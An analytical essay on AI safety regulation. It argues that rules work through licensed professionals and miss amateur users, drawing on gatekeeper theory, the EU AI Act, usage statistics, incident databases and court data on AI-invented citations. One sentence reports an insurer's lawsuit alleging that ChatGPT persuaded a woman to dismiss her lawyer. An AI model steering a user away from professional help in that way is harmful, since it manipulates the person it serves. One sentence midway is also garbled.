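# AI Safety Rules for Professionals and the Amateur Users They Miss

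## Why do AI safety rules run through professionals, and whom do they leave out?

Rules for the safe use of artificial intelligence (AI) come from legislatures, which pass statutes; from licensing boards and courts, which discipline the people under their authority; and from AI companies, which write terms of use for their customers. Many of these rules place the duty of safe use on people who use AI at work. A lawyer must check a chatbot's citations before filing them, and a doctor must weigh a program's suggested diagnosis against what they observe in the patient.

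A professional intermediary is a licensed or contractually bound person who stands between an AI tool and the public and is responsible for its use. An amateur user does the same tasks with the same tools but doesn't have that duty, because they act without the licence, employer or contract through which the task is normally regulated. The term describes a person's position, not their talent, so a surgeon who asks a chatbot about a boundary dispute is an amateur user of legal AI.

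Amateur users can cause harm on purpose or by accident, and the two call for different controls. Misuse means deliberately using AI to harm others or break the law, such as having a model write code to break into a neighbour's network. Mistaken reliance means acting in good faith on wrong AI output and harming oneself or others, as when a tenant cites a court decision that does not exist or a parent gives a child the wrong dose. Misuse calls for refusal, detection and punishment, because someone intent on it will look for a way round any warning. People who rely on a wrong answer would welcome a correction, and punishing them afterwards does little for anyone already harmed. Some cases fall in between, such as a litigant who suspects that a citation is false and files it anyway.

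### What a licence does

In a regulated profession, the state forbids a kind of work to anyone without a licence, and grants licences to people who have the required training and pass an examination and a check of their record. Licence holders must then stay competent, refuse work beyond their competence, and check whatever goes out under their name, including the work of juniors. Often they must also be insured. England and Wales require insurance of solicitors' firms, and Oregon and Idaho require it of lawyers in private practice, though most US states do not. Because insurers have to pay for mistakes, they have their own reasons to ask how a firm catches them.

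Clients, patients, judges and colleagues can complain about a professional's mistake to the licensing body, which can demand records and hold a hearing. Its penalties range from a reprimand to suspension to loss of the licence. Professionals take the earlier steps seriously because losing the licence would cost them all the future income they trained for years to earn. A private person who makes the same mistake risks nothing comparable.

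Professional licensing deliberately restricts services to other people while leaving people free to help themselves. Most US states forbid the unauthorised practice of law, meaning legal services given to others without a licence, but they let people act for themselves. A self-represented litigant (in the United States, a "pro se" litigant) breaks no rule by conducting a case without a lawyer. Similarly, nobody needs a medical licence to decide what to do about their own chest pain. Licensing left self-help unrestricted partly because untrained people could not get very far, but AI changes how far they can get.

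Law and medicine applied their existing duties to AI rather than writing new codes. The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest US lawyers' association, did so in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, which goes through its model rules of conduct one at a time. Under the duty of competence, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their particular tool can and cannot do, but they need not become experts in the technology. How much they must check its output depends on the tool and the task. They need a client's informed consent before entering the client's confidential information into a tool that learns from its inputs, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. They must verify citations before filing and correct any false statement they have already made to a court. Managers must set policies and train staff. Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the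 time they actually spend, even if the job would once have taken longer. The opinion is advisory, since the ABA cannot discipline anyone. State courts and bars can, and most of them use rules modelled on the ABA's.

Medicine has a near equivalent in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), a report by the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), the umbrella body of the US agencies that license doctors. Under the report, as quoted by Law360, "failure to apply human judgment to any output of AI" violates a physician's professional duties. The report is also non-binding, but a commentary on JD Supra, a site for law firms' publications, explains that doctors should take note of it because the boards behind it regulate them and nine of those boards had people on the drafting committee. The American Medical Association's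 framework likewise keeps physicians responsible for clinical judgment however much information the software processes.

So in both professions, a named person is responsible for a machine's wrong answer and can lose their livelihood over it. An ethics opinion cannot show whether that person actually checks the machine's answers.

### The theory of the gatekeeper

Legal scholars have a general explanation for why states regulate this way. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on people who could have prevented a wrong but neither committed it nor were its main beneficiaries. Kraakman defines gatekeeper liability as liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. This turns the wrongdoer's business contacts into "de facto cops on the beat". For example, an auditor can stop a fraudulent share sale by refusing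 to sign the accounts.

Gatekeepers are easier to regulate than potential wrongdoers, who are numerous, hard to find and often unable to pay a penalty. There are few gatekeepers, they appear on a register, and they do business repeatedly. An auditor who accepts a fee from a fraudulent client gains a small fraction of what the fraud would bring in and risks the whole practice. A moderate penalty can therefore deter the auditor when a far heavier one would not deter the fraudster.

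Gilson (1990) applied the idea to lawsuits. Some parties sue for strategic reasons, with little interest in the merits, and Gilson argued that judges who punish such suits after the event will always catch too few of them. Lawyers could screen them out beforehand if they were willing and their clients let them, but this would miss suits brought by people who represent themselves.

Gatekeeping has well-known flaws even where gatekeepers exist. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, lists three: gatekeepers may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongs, they depend for their income on the clients they are supposed to monitor, and when several work on one deal, they can miss problems that fall between their roles. Tuch also argues that gatekeeper liability is worth having only if, added to the direct liability of wrongdoers, it deters wrongs more cheaply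 than the alternatives would, and policy makers can rarely establish that.

Professional gatekeepers can stop only amateurs who need their cooperation. People have needed professionals for their knowledge and their authority, and AI supplies only the knowledge. A chatbot will draft a legal complaint for anyone, and the court will accept it from a person who sues in their own name. But a chatbot cannot represent a company in US federal court, where a company must appear through a lawyer, and in most places it cannot sign a prescription. AI has weakened professional gatekeeping most where people needed professionals for their expertise and no law required their signature.

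The theory also covers only half of what a professional does. Kraakman wrote about misconduct, which a lawyer can help prevent by turning away a fraudulent client. But lawyers also catch honest clients' mistakes, such as a misread deadline. People who go without a lawyer lose both services, and most of them will miss the help with mistakes more.

Most people who write software are not regulated the way doctors are. They need no licence to build a program that millions of people will run, and no board can bar them from the work if they do it badly. The US council that sets engineering licence exams offered one in software from 2013 but dropped it in 2019, after it had attracted fewer than a hundred candidates.

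Instead, the rules come through contracts. Employers set rules for their staff, customers write security requirements into their orders, and AI companies attach terms to the use of their models. Some offer vetted access, meaning fuller capabilities for users whose identity or occupation they have checked. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes how regulators have come to depend on this kind of private enforcement. They require large firms to police other businesses, which the firms do by writing inspection rights into their contracts and by pressuring or punishing those who break the terms. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission's 2019 settlement with Facebook required the company to cut off app developers who would not certify that they followed its data rules.

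A contract is a weaker tie than a licence. A lawyer who loses the licence can no longer practise in that state at all, while a developer whom one AI company cuts off can open an account with another the same afternoon. Van Loo's worry runs the other way, that badly designed arrangements of this kind hand firms a large and unaccountable power. Both concerns seem right to me

ntion together, since the same company can be too lax with one customer and too arbitrary with the next.

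### Private use under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, writes the distinction between professionals and amateurs into law. It assigns most of its duties to providers, who develop an AI system or have one developed and put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use an AI system under their own authority. Article 3(4) excludes personal non-professional activity from the definition of deployer, and Article 2(10) adds that the Act's obligations for deployers do not apply to individuals using AI systems for purely personal, non-professional activity. The drafters repeated the definition in Recital 13, where they also recognized that the use of a system may affect people other than the deployer.

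Whether someone counts as a professional depends on the activity. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), anyone who regularly gains an economic benefit, or otherwise acts in a trade or freelance capacity, is a professional. A user is exempt from the deployer role only if the activity is personal as well as non-professional, so a volunteer who runs a chatbot for a charity is presumably still a deployer. Fabiano (2025), in *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act*, identifies freelancers and small business owners as the cases that need closer examination.

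The European Commission holds that criminal activity is never purely personal, even when the offender seeks no gain, so the AI Act still applies to amateur fraudsters. But they are unlikely to label a fake video because Article 50 requires it, so criminal law has to address the fraud.

Lawful but public uses have been harder to classify. Conventus Law, a legal news site, reported that a draft of the Commission's later guidance would have denied the exclusion to a person who shares a deepfake (a realistic AI-made image, video or recording) of a local mayor to criticise policy. The final text, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), lists deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and share on social media as outside the Act's scope, along with students' homework. Both sets of guidelines are non-binding,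 and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the Act's meaning.

The exclusion removes the deployer's duties but not the provider's. A private person need not label a deepfake, tell people that an emotion-recognition system is analysing them, or provide the human oversight that the Act will require of those who deploy high-risk systems. But if someone makes a deepfake for a family Christmas card, the European Commission still expects the provider to have marked the image in machine-readable form. Similarly, an autistic person who uses an emotion-recognition system privately has no duties under the Act, while the company that sells it must meet every requirement for a high-risk product. Data protection, consumer and criminal law also continue to apply under their own rules.

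Suppose a clinic in the EU uses a general-purpose chatbot to check whether a patient can safely take two medicines together, and the patient asks the same chatbot the same question at home. In both cases, the provider must design the chatbot so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious, and must mark its text as AI-generated. The patient is told about the AI directly at home but may not be at the clinic, because the Commission reads the duty to inform people as covering direct interaction, and at the clinic it is the doctor who consults the chatbot and then speaks to the patient.

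Only the clinic is a deployer, not the patient, but for now that difference is smaller than it sounds. According to the law firm Cooley, a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and it softened the duty to train staff in AI. A general-purpose chatbot may not count as high-risk at all, unless the clinic changes its intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, in which case the Act treats the clinic as a provider.

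The clinic's patient today relies mostly on protections older than the Act. The doctor has a duty to check the answer and could lose their licence, and the patient can complain or sue. At home, nobody else is there to catch a wrong answer about the two medicines. Repealing Article 2(10) would not change that, because a legal duty of oversight does not give the patient the knowledge to carry it out.

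### Four places where a rule can attach

If no professional stands between the tool and the harm, a rule has to apply instead to the provider, the service that hosts the model, the user, or the institution where the harm occurs.

A rule on providers affects every user, including amateurs, because providers decide what a model refuses to do and which warnings it gives. In 2025 the European Commission said it expects providers to build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse that would breach the AI Act's prohibitions, and to exclude such uses in their terms. But a provider often cannot know who is asking a question or why. Nurses, worried parents and poisoners all ask how much of a drug is dangerous, and a provider that always refuses to answer treats them alike.

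A hosted model runs on the servers of its provider or another company, which can also see how people use it and close their accounts. In the Commission's view, providers should act on prohibited misuse they learn of, and they are most likely to learn of it when the system runs on a platform they control, although their checks must not become general monitoring of users. The host is a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense, and it has the conflict of interest that Tuch describes because its revenue comes from the subscriptions of the people it watches.

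Tuch also examines a possible remedy that Gadinis and Mangels borrowed from anti-money-laundering law, in which gatekeepers would report suspicions to a regulator in return for immunity. Tuch objects that broad immunity would remove their incentive to keep checking, while narrow immunity would make reporting one more burden. The proposal concerned gatekeepers in corporate deals, but the same problem would arise for an AI host with a duty to report.

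Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, run them on a private machine without a hosting company, and alter them, including their safeguards. The EU AI Act exempts free and open-source systems from many of its duties, though the European Commission confirms that the exemption does not cover prohibited practices, high-risk systems or the transparency rules. Even where the provider still has duties, it cannot see what people do with the model on their own computers.

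Criminal law and negligence law apply to users whichever model they choose. But enforcing these laws brings back the problem that gatekeepers were meant to solve, because users are numerous, hard to find and often unable to pay. The threat of punishment deters some misuse, but it does much less to prevent mistaken reliance, because people who believe an answer do not think they are taking a risk.

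The last candidate is the institution where the harm arrives, such as the court that receives a filing, the bank that receives a payment order or the company whose network is attacked. It does not need to know which tool someone used or whether that person holds a licence. A judge can penalise anyone who files a false citation, and a well-defended network resists both experts and beginners. But an institution can act only on what reaches it, and a patient who follows wrong advice at home reaches the hospital after the harm is done.

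## How much AI use is amateur, and what can counts of harm show?

Anyone who says that amateurs cause most AI-related harm, or very little of it, needs to know both how much amateurs use AI and how much harm they do. A group that makes up most users will have most of the accidents even if it is no more careless than anyone else. AI companies can count use because the messages pass through their servers, but nobody has comparable data on harm.

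### Private use and use at work

The largest study covers ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort a representative sample of messages from consumer accounts. The share unrelated to work rose from 53% in mid-2024 to more than 70% a year later. Work use grew to 3.4 times its earlier volume, while private use grew to eight times. Most of the shift came from people who already had accounts and asked more private questions the longer they used the chatbot. OpenAI economists wrote the study with David Deming of Harvard. It drew on 1.5 million conversations, according to the company's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*.

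OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular data release. For the first edition, it took 100,000 messages a month from adults' consumer accounts and had a model judge whether each one was likely part of someone's work. Under the model's instructions, for example, a request to rewrite an HR complaint counts as work, and a question about whether ice reduces pimples counts as private use.

The balance between work and non-work use has changed little since 2025. In February, OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) put work at around 30% of consumer messages worldwide and around 35% in India. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes a steady decline in work-related messaging from July 2024 to December 2025, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reported that the first quarter was in line with past trends. By August, more than a billion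 people were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

OpenAI (2026) excludes users who say they are under 18 and people who have opted out of having their chats used for training. The October update, *Signals individual data* (OpenAI, 2026), covers use up to September. It also omits business accounts and the coding agent Codex, and OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. Private use therefore almost certainly makes up less than 70% of all use of OpenAI's products.

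Work makes up a larger share of conversations with Claude, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) sorts conversations into work, coursework and personal use. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use rose from 35% to 42% and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, so work accounted for 46% in both months. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that personal use made up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, when people turned from business letters and slide decks to emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. Presumably, many of them use Claude as professionals during the week and as amateurs at weekends.

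Outsiders can rarely check such figures, because the companies keep the conversations. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, a separate study with the same title as the OpenAI one, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. Personal use accounted for 55–64% in every country, and coursework was about as common as work, so work made up only about a fifth. The participants came from a website for paid online micro-tasks and many were students, so the results cannot be generalized to whole countries. Still, these conversations, which OpenAI did not select, confirm that work is the smaller part of consumer use.

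The polling firm Gallup counts people instead of messages. In its survey of a random sample of US employees, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% said in August that they used AI in their job at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. Daily use reached 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services. Only 26% of employees said that their organisation had communicated a clear plan for adopting AI, so at least 27% were using it at work without one. Employers without an adoption plan may well also lack rules about safe use, though the two are different.

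Use at work can also be amateur use. *Work at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study (Chin and Richmond, 2026), compared the work messages of US users in eight occupational groups with each occupation's traditional tasks. Most messages concerned generic tasks such as writing emails. Of the rest, 43.5% concerned another occupation's work, and the proportion was higher in human resources (69%) and customer service (77%). Much of this is harmless, since nobody needs a licence to write an advertisement or fix a spreadsheet. But Chin and Richmond suggest that a worker in a small business may also ask AI to review a contract because there is no specialist to do it, which would make that worker an amateur user of legal AI.

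Most private use, such as asking for a recipe, has nothing to do with any regulated task. Surveys give a rough idea of how many people use chatbots for help that a professional would otherwise provide. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 47.0% of the ChatGPT users surveyed had used it for health and wellness advice, 35.3% for personal finances, 26.7% for mental health support and 12.7% for legal guidance. These figures include anyone who had ever done so, and they rely on respondents' memory and candour. The same respondents reported much less sexual roleplay and software development than studies of actual chats find.

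No message classifier can fully distinguish "private" use from "amateur" use. A tenant drafting a reply to a landlord's claim and a paralegal drafting the same reply for a client might type identical words, and the model that sorts OpenAI's messages has no data on the sender's occupation.

### Who records the harm

Claims about amateurs draw on five kinds of count, and each one starts with a different person noticing something.

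| Count | Who records it | What triggers an entry | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court decisions | Judges, and researchers who collect their rulings | A judge finds a problem and writes about it | People whose errors nobody spotted, and everyone who never went to court |
| Banned accounts | AI companies | A company decides that a user broke its terms | Undetected users, customers of other companies, and people who run models on their own machines |
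| Incident databases | Non-profit and intergovernmental bodies | A news outlet reports an alleged harm | People whose mishaps never made the news |
| Lawsuits | Courts | Someone files a claim | People who cannot afford to sue, or who settle first |
| Surveys | Pollsters and academics | A respondent reports a use or a harm | People outside the sample, and those who never learned that an answer was wrong |

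Court decisions and account bans record different conduct. The public database of rulings on AI-invented citations consists largely of cases of mistaken reliance, while a list such as Anthropic's of accounts banned for cyber misuse contains only suspected wrongdoers. Believing a wrong answer about a medicine, for example, does not lead to a ban. Adding the two counts would produce a total with no clear meaning, and a ban does not show that anyone came to harm.

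Some sources that look independent also draw on bans. In the summary of its 2025 report on data breaches, the telecoms company Verizon cites evidence of attackers using generative AI "as reported by the AI platforms themselves", according to the news site TechInformed. If a provider's report and Verizon's show the same pattern, both may rest on the same observations.

Someone harmed by another person's use of AI has little reason to sue an amateur who cannot pay, but good reason to sue a hospital, an insured law firm or the AI company. Amateurs will therefore appear in this count more often as claimants than as defendants, even if they harm other people as often as professionals do.

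Incident databases come closest to covering every field. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, maintained by a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, held 1,366 incidents from 5,499 reports in March 2026. An entry requires only an alleged harm or near miss involving an AI system. Each entry names the organisation that allegedly operated the system, so the format suits a case like a faulty hiring program better than one where a person uses a chatbot alone. The other well-known database belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the OECD uses language models to pick out incidents and also lists "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm. Totals from the two databases may therefore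 not be comparable.

Both databases take their incidents from news articles, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the data lack logs of what the AI system did. Developers may have these logs, but outsiders cannot study them. Under the EU AI Act, companies whose models are powerful enough to pose a systemic risk must tell the authorities about serious incidents. This should improve the record of grave failures, but it will do less for minor ones in the home, such as a wrong dose that made a child sick for a day.

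*A pragmatic classification framework* treats even a database that overcounts some incidents as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because people heavily underreport AI-related harm. But a lower bound on the total doesn't show how the missing incidents divide between amateurs and professionals. If most of them involved amateurs, the databases understate the amateur share, perhaps by a lot.

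Recent analyses of AI incidents across fields do not sort them by the user's skill or licence. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) started with 286 workplace incidents and used a language model to match them to job tasks. This shows which kinds of work go wrong, but not whether the worker had any training for it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls incident analysis in AI safety "nascent" and argues that analysis across many incidents needs a common taxonomy and reporting system. Unless the original reports record whether the user held a licence or worked under supervision, later researchers will have to guess from news stories.

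The most prominent cross-field review is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). In a passage quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the report states that many tools for making harmful synthetic content are free or cheap, need no technical expertise and allow anonymous use. The press release, carried by the news agency AAP as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, adds that underground marketplaces sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill needed for cyberattacks. Lower skill requirements make more amateur attacks likely, but skilled criminals can buy the same tools to save time, so these findings don't show who carries out most of the attacks. Anonymous use makes that even harder to find out.

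### A worked example

Suppose people use an AI tool 100,000 times in a year and 100 harmful incidents are recorded. Amateurs account for 70% of the uses and 60% of the recorded incidents. These numbers are hypothetical, although 70% is close to the share of consumer ChatGPT use that is for private purposes.

Amateurs then have 60 recorded incidents in 70,000 uses, or about 0.86 per thousand. Professionals have 40 in 30,000, or about 1.33 per thousand. The amateurs' rate per use is 36% lower, even though they cause most of the recorded incidents.

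Unequal detection can reverse this. Suppose that one in two incidents involving a professional reaches the record, but only one in five involving an amateur. The true totals are then 80 and 300, and the true rates are about 2.7 per thousand for professionals and 4.3 for amateurs. Amateurs now do worse, by a factor of 1.6. In general:

true ratio of amateur to professional rates = recorded ratio × (professional detection rate ÷ amateur detection rate)

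The recorded ratio is 0.64, so the ranking reverses if a professional's incident is more than about 1.56 times as likely to be recorded as an amateur's. A difference of that size could easily arise, because clients, insurers and licensing boards can all expose a professional's mistake, while a person who follows bad advice at home may never tell anyone.

Professional incidents can also go unrecorded more often than amateur ones. A firm can settle quietly with an injured client, and an AI company may watch consumer accounts more closely than business ones. If half of amateur incidents were recorded but only a fifth of professional ones, the true amateur rate would be about a quarter of the professional rate. The recorded figures are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which is right.

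Errors in the count of uses can also change the comparison. Suppose the 100,000 uses covered only consumer accounts, as OpenAI's figures do, while the incidents came from all types of account. Adding about 17,000 professional uses on business accounts would lower the amateur share of use to 60% and make the two recorded rates equal. If there were more than that, amateurs would have the higher recorded rate, even with the same list of incidents.

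The mix of tasks can have a larger effect than either. If only 5,000 of the amateurs' 70,000 uses were risky, compared with 10,000 of the professionals' 30,000, and all the recorded incidents came from those uses, the rates would be 12 incidents per thousand risky uses for amateurs and 4 for professionals. A fair comparison therefore has to look at uses of the same kind, such as court filings drafted with AI, and for most kinds nobody knows how many uses there are.

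The rate of incidents per use can help show whether a licence makes AI use safer, though professionals may take on harder tasks. Estimating how much harm the professional rules miss requires the amateurs' share of incidents instead. In the example, rules that bind only professionals don't cover 60 of the 100 recorded incidents, however careful the average amateur is.

Comparisons between professionals and amateurs are most trustworthy where the same people check both groups' work. Courts come fairly close, because the same judges read filings from lawyers and from people representing themselves. However, a false citation is counted only if someone looks it up.

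## Who files AI-invented citations in court?

A language model asked for legal authority can invent a case, complete with a name, page reference and quotation. Lawyers call this a hallucination. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan penalised two lawyers in June 2023 for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Since then, judges around the world have written more than 2,300 decisions about hallucinated material. In the United States, about 60% of these decisions concern self-represented litigants and about 40% concern lawyers.

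### One researcher's list

Most figures on the subject come from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches at HEC Paris. He started it in April 2025, after noticing how little data there was on hallucinations in court. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

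Each entry is a court decision. Charlotin includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated content. At his discretion, he also includes some decisions where someone alleged AI use but the court did not confirm it. The hallucination is usually an invented case, but it can also be a false quotation from a real case or a wrong account of what a real case decided.

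The database leaves out errors that nobody spots, false citations that a judge notices but ignores, and decisions that neither Charlotin nor his informants find.

Other lists give different totals from Charlotin's, which had 1,058 US cases in early June 2026. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that, at about the same time, the legal research service Lexis had put a warning about hallucinated citations on 889 decisions and Westlaw, another such service, on 797. Charlotin told Robert that his coverage is particularly strong for the United States because court information is more accessible there. A separate UK tracker kept by a barrister reached 100 cases in October, including suspected ones, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

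Most entries do not record a penalty. A spring 2026 version of the database has 25 US entries dated 1 to 8 April. In 17, the judge only gave a warning or an admonishment, or Charlotin recorded no outcome. In three more, the judge ordered a lawyer to explain the citations. The other five had heavier consequences: a struck brief, two dismissals, an unspecified sanction, and an appeals court's removal of a lawyer from a criminal case without pay.

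Such a list is easy to misquote. In April 2026, the law professor Harry Surden told a Stanford conference that at least 1,000 incidents of lawyers filing fabricated citations were on record in federal courts (Saxena, 2026, *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*). If that figure came from Charlotin's list, it was far too high. Even in June, the list's 1,058 US entries covered both state and federal courts, and only about 40% concerned lawyers.

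The most detailed recent breakdown comes from Vaquill, a company that sells US legal data. It downloaded the database on 12 October 2026, when it contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American. Of the US entries, 885 named a self-represented litigant and 587 a lawyer. About 20 named neither, because they concerned experts, judges or prosecutors.

Vaquill sells a product, but its figures fit what others found. UNC Law Library put the US split at about 60% to 40% in June. In November, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), a guide from the non-profit Free Law Project, reported over 2,000 decisions worldwide, more than 800 of which involved licensed lawyers. All these counts use the same database, so they would repeat any mistakes in Charlotin's labels. One person who read the underlying court orders found few mistakes. Of 117 entries labelled as legal professionals,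 two concerned self-represented litigants and one was a duplicate.

### Lawyers' errors grew just as fast

Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford wanted to know which lawyers were getting caught. Her paper *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* starts with data downloaded on 9 October 2025, which contained 160 US cases with self-represented litigants and, after corrections, 114 with lawyers.

Over the next year, entries involving self-represented litigants grew 5.5-fold and those involving lawyers grew 5.1-fold, so the self-represented share of the two groups rose from 58% to 60%. Some of the growth may come from better detection, since a famous database attracts more referrals, but that would presumably affect both groups.

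Lawyers had good reason to become more careful during that year. The ABA's opinion on AI was already more than a year old, *Mata* was notorious, and judges were fining lawyers and referring them to their bars. Self-represented litigants had no licence to lose and no compulsory training. If the threat of discipline had been making lawyers steadily safer relative to self-represented litigants, lawyers' share of the entries should have fallen clearly, but it hardly moved.

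This is only weak evidence against a growing deterrent effect, because nobody knows how fast each group's use of AI grew. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If lawyers' use grew faster than that of self-represented litigants, lawyers may have made fewer errors per use even though their share of the entries did not fall. We also cannot tell from the split how many errors the duty to check prevented throughout the period.

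A simpler reason to expect limited deterrence is that, in many of the cases Pfefferkorn read, the lawyers had not understood that AI tools could be wrong. They were therefore as hard to deter as amateurs who rely on a wrong answer. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, one of them in four cases within 30 days, although some of those filings may predate the first reprimand.

Pfefferkorn also looked up the size of 129 firms and government offices. Of these, 90% were small, with 65 solo practices and 51 that had between 2 and 25 lawyers. Only two had more than 1,000. All these lawyers hold the same kind of licence, but a solo practitioner has no colleague to read the draft and no technology department to choose the software. This suggests that whether lawyers use AI safely depends partly on the organisation around them, and that a licence alone gives limited protection.

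The 90% figure warrants some caution because solo and small practices dominate the US legal profession. Pfefferkorn did not compare their share of the errors with their share of court filings. Large firms may make fewer errors, or they may file fewer of the briefs in which such errors are discovered.

Specialist software does not solve the problem either. Vaquill found a named tool in 117 of the 587 lawyer entries in October 2026. About 57 of those mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers. The lawyer who lost his appointment in the criminal appeal *United States v. Farris* had used Westlaw's CoCounsel.

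### Comparing errors with caseloads

Self-represented litigants account for most of the entries but a small part of the federal caseload. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that 16.8% of federal civil cases in the fiscal year 2025 had a self-represented party, leaving out prisoners' cases. Dividing one ratio by the other gives:

(885 ÷ 587) ÷ (16.8 ÷ 83.2) = 1.51 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 7.5

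If recorded errors were proportional to caseload, there would be about 119 entries for self-represented litigants alongside the 587 for lawyers. There are 885, about 7.5 times as many.

However, this doesn't mean that a person without a lawyer is 7.5 times as likely to file an invented citation. The 885 and 587 come from every kind of US court over more than three years, while the 16.8% describes one kind of case in one year. The result changes a great deal depending on which cases are used for comparison.

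| Caseload used for comparison | Self-represented share | Resulting ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Federal civil cases, fiscal year 2025 | 16.8% | 7.5 |
| Federal civil plaintiffs, last quarter of fiscal year 2025 | 22.3% | 5.3 |
| Sides in federal civil cases, fiscal year 2025 | about 8.4% | about 16 |
| Litigants in state courts, rough estimate | 75% | 0.5 |

The second row allows for timing. Most entries are recent, and the self-represented share has been rising, so a later figure may fit better.

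The third row accounts for lawsuits usually having two sides. Shah and Levy count a case as self-represented if either party lacks a lawyer, but the other party usually has one, who also files briefs and can make mistakes. If one side in each of those cases is self-represented, the self-represented share of all sides is half of 16.8%, or 8.4%. That is too low as a share of the sides that file, because many cases end before the defendant has filed anything.

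State courts make the largest difference. They produced about 340 of the 1,058 US entries in June and hear over 90% of civil litigation. Panellists at the Stanford conference Saxena covered said three-quarters of litigants appear without a lawyer. The estimate is loose, and many of these litigants probably never file a document that cites a case. But if it held for the whole list, self-represented litigants would have half as many entries as expected from their numbers.

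Another problem is that the 16.8% excludes prisoners, who file most self-represented federal cases, as TechSpot notes. Nothing in Charlotin's definition excludes them. Adding prisoners to the caseload would lower the ratio.

Judges and opponents also do not check everyone's citations equally. Courts screen many self-represented complaints for frivolous claims, which gives them an extra chance to notice a false citation. A self-represented opponent may be less able to check what a lawyer cites. But a judge may write about a lawyer's invented case because it is a matter for discipline, and pass over the same mistake by a confused tenant.

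Unequal checking could explain the whole gap in federal court only if a self-represented litigant's error were about seven times as likely to be recorded as a lawyer's. That difference seems too large, so people without lawyers probably do file more invented citations per federal case. Nobody has good enough data to say whether the same is true in state courts. The federal ratio also cannot show whether self-represented litigants use AI more often than lawyers do or check its output less.

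### More people are suing without a lawyer

Shah and Levy, doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Southern California, examined records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases since 2005 to see whether AI had changed who goes to court. The share of self-represented cases stayed at around 11% for almost two decades, then reached 14.5% in fiscal year 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of self-represented cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490.

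The increase came almost entirely from plaintiffs. Cases with only a self-represented defendant fell from an average of 4,650 to 3,896. Growth was concentrated in types of case where people had often gone without a lawyer before, such as civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, and there was almost none in fields like patents. In all but six states, filings in 2025 exceeded those in any year before AI.

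Shah and Levy explain this with a simple model. A person with a grievance can hire a lawyer, do the work alone or stay out of court. AI makes the work easier to do alone, so some people who would have stayed out of court now sue, and some who would have hired a lawyer now represent themselves. An insurer suing OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT persuaded one woman to dismiss her lawyer. But the number of cases brought by lawyers did not fall overall, which suggests that most of the extra plaintiffs would not otherwise have sued.

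Shah and Levy ran a sample of 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share flagged then rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in early 2026. Because each year's sample was only 200 complaints, the true share for 2026 could be anywhere from about 13% to 24%.

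The 18% covers complaints by both lawyers and self-represented litigants, and the latter are underrepresented because the documents come from an archive filled mainly by lawyers, journalists and researchers. So the figure is not the rate of AI use among amateurs, which may well be higher.

State courts may see even more AI-written text. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of it in over a third of the 2026 civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection cases, in two California counties. The researchers had to recalibrate their detectors because tools trained on ordinary language are less reliable on legal boilerplate.

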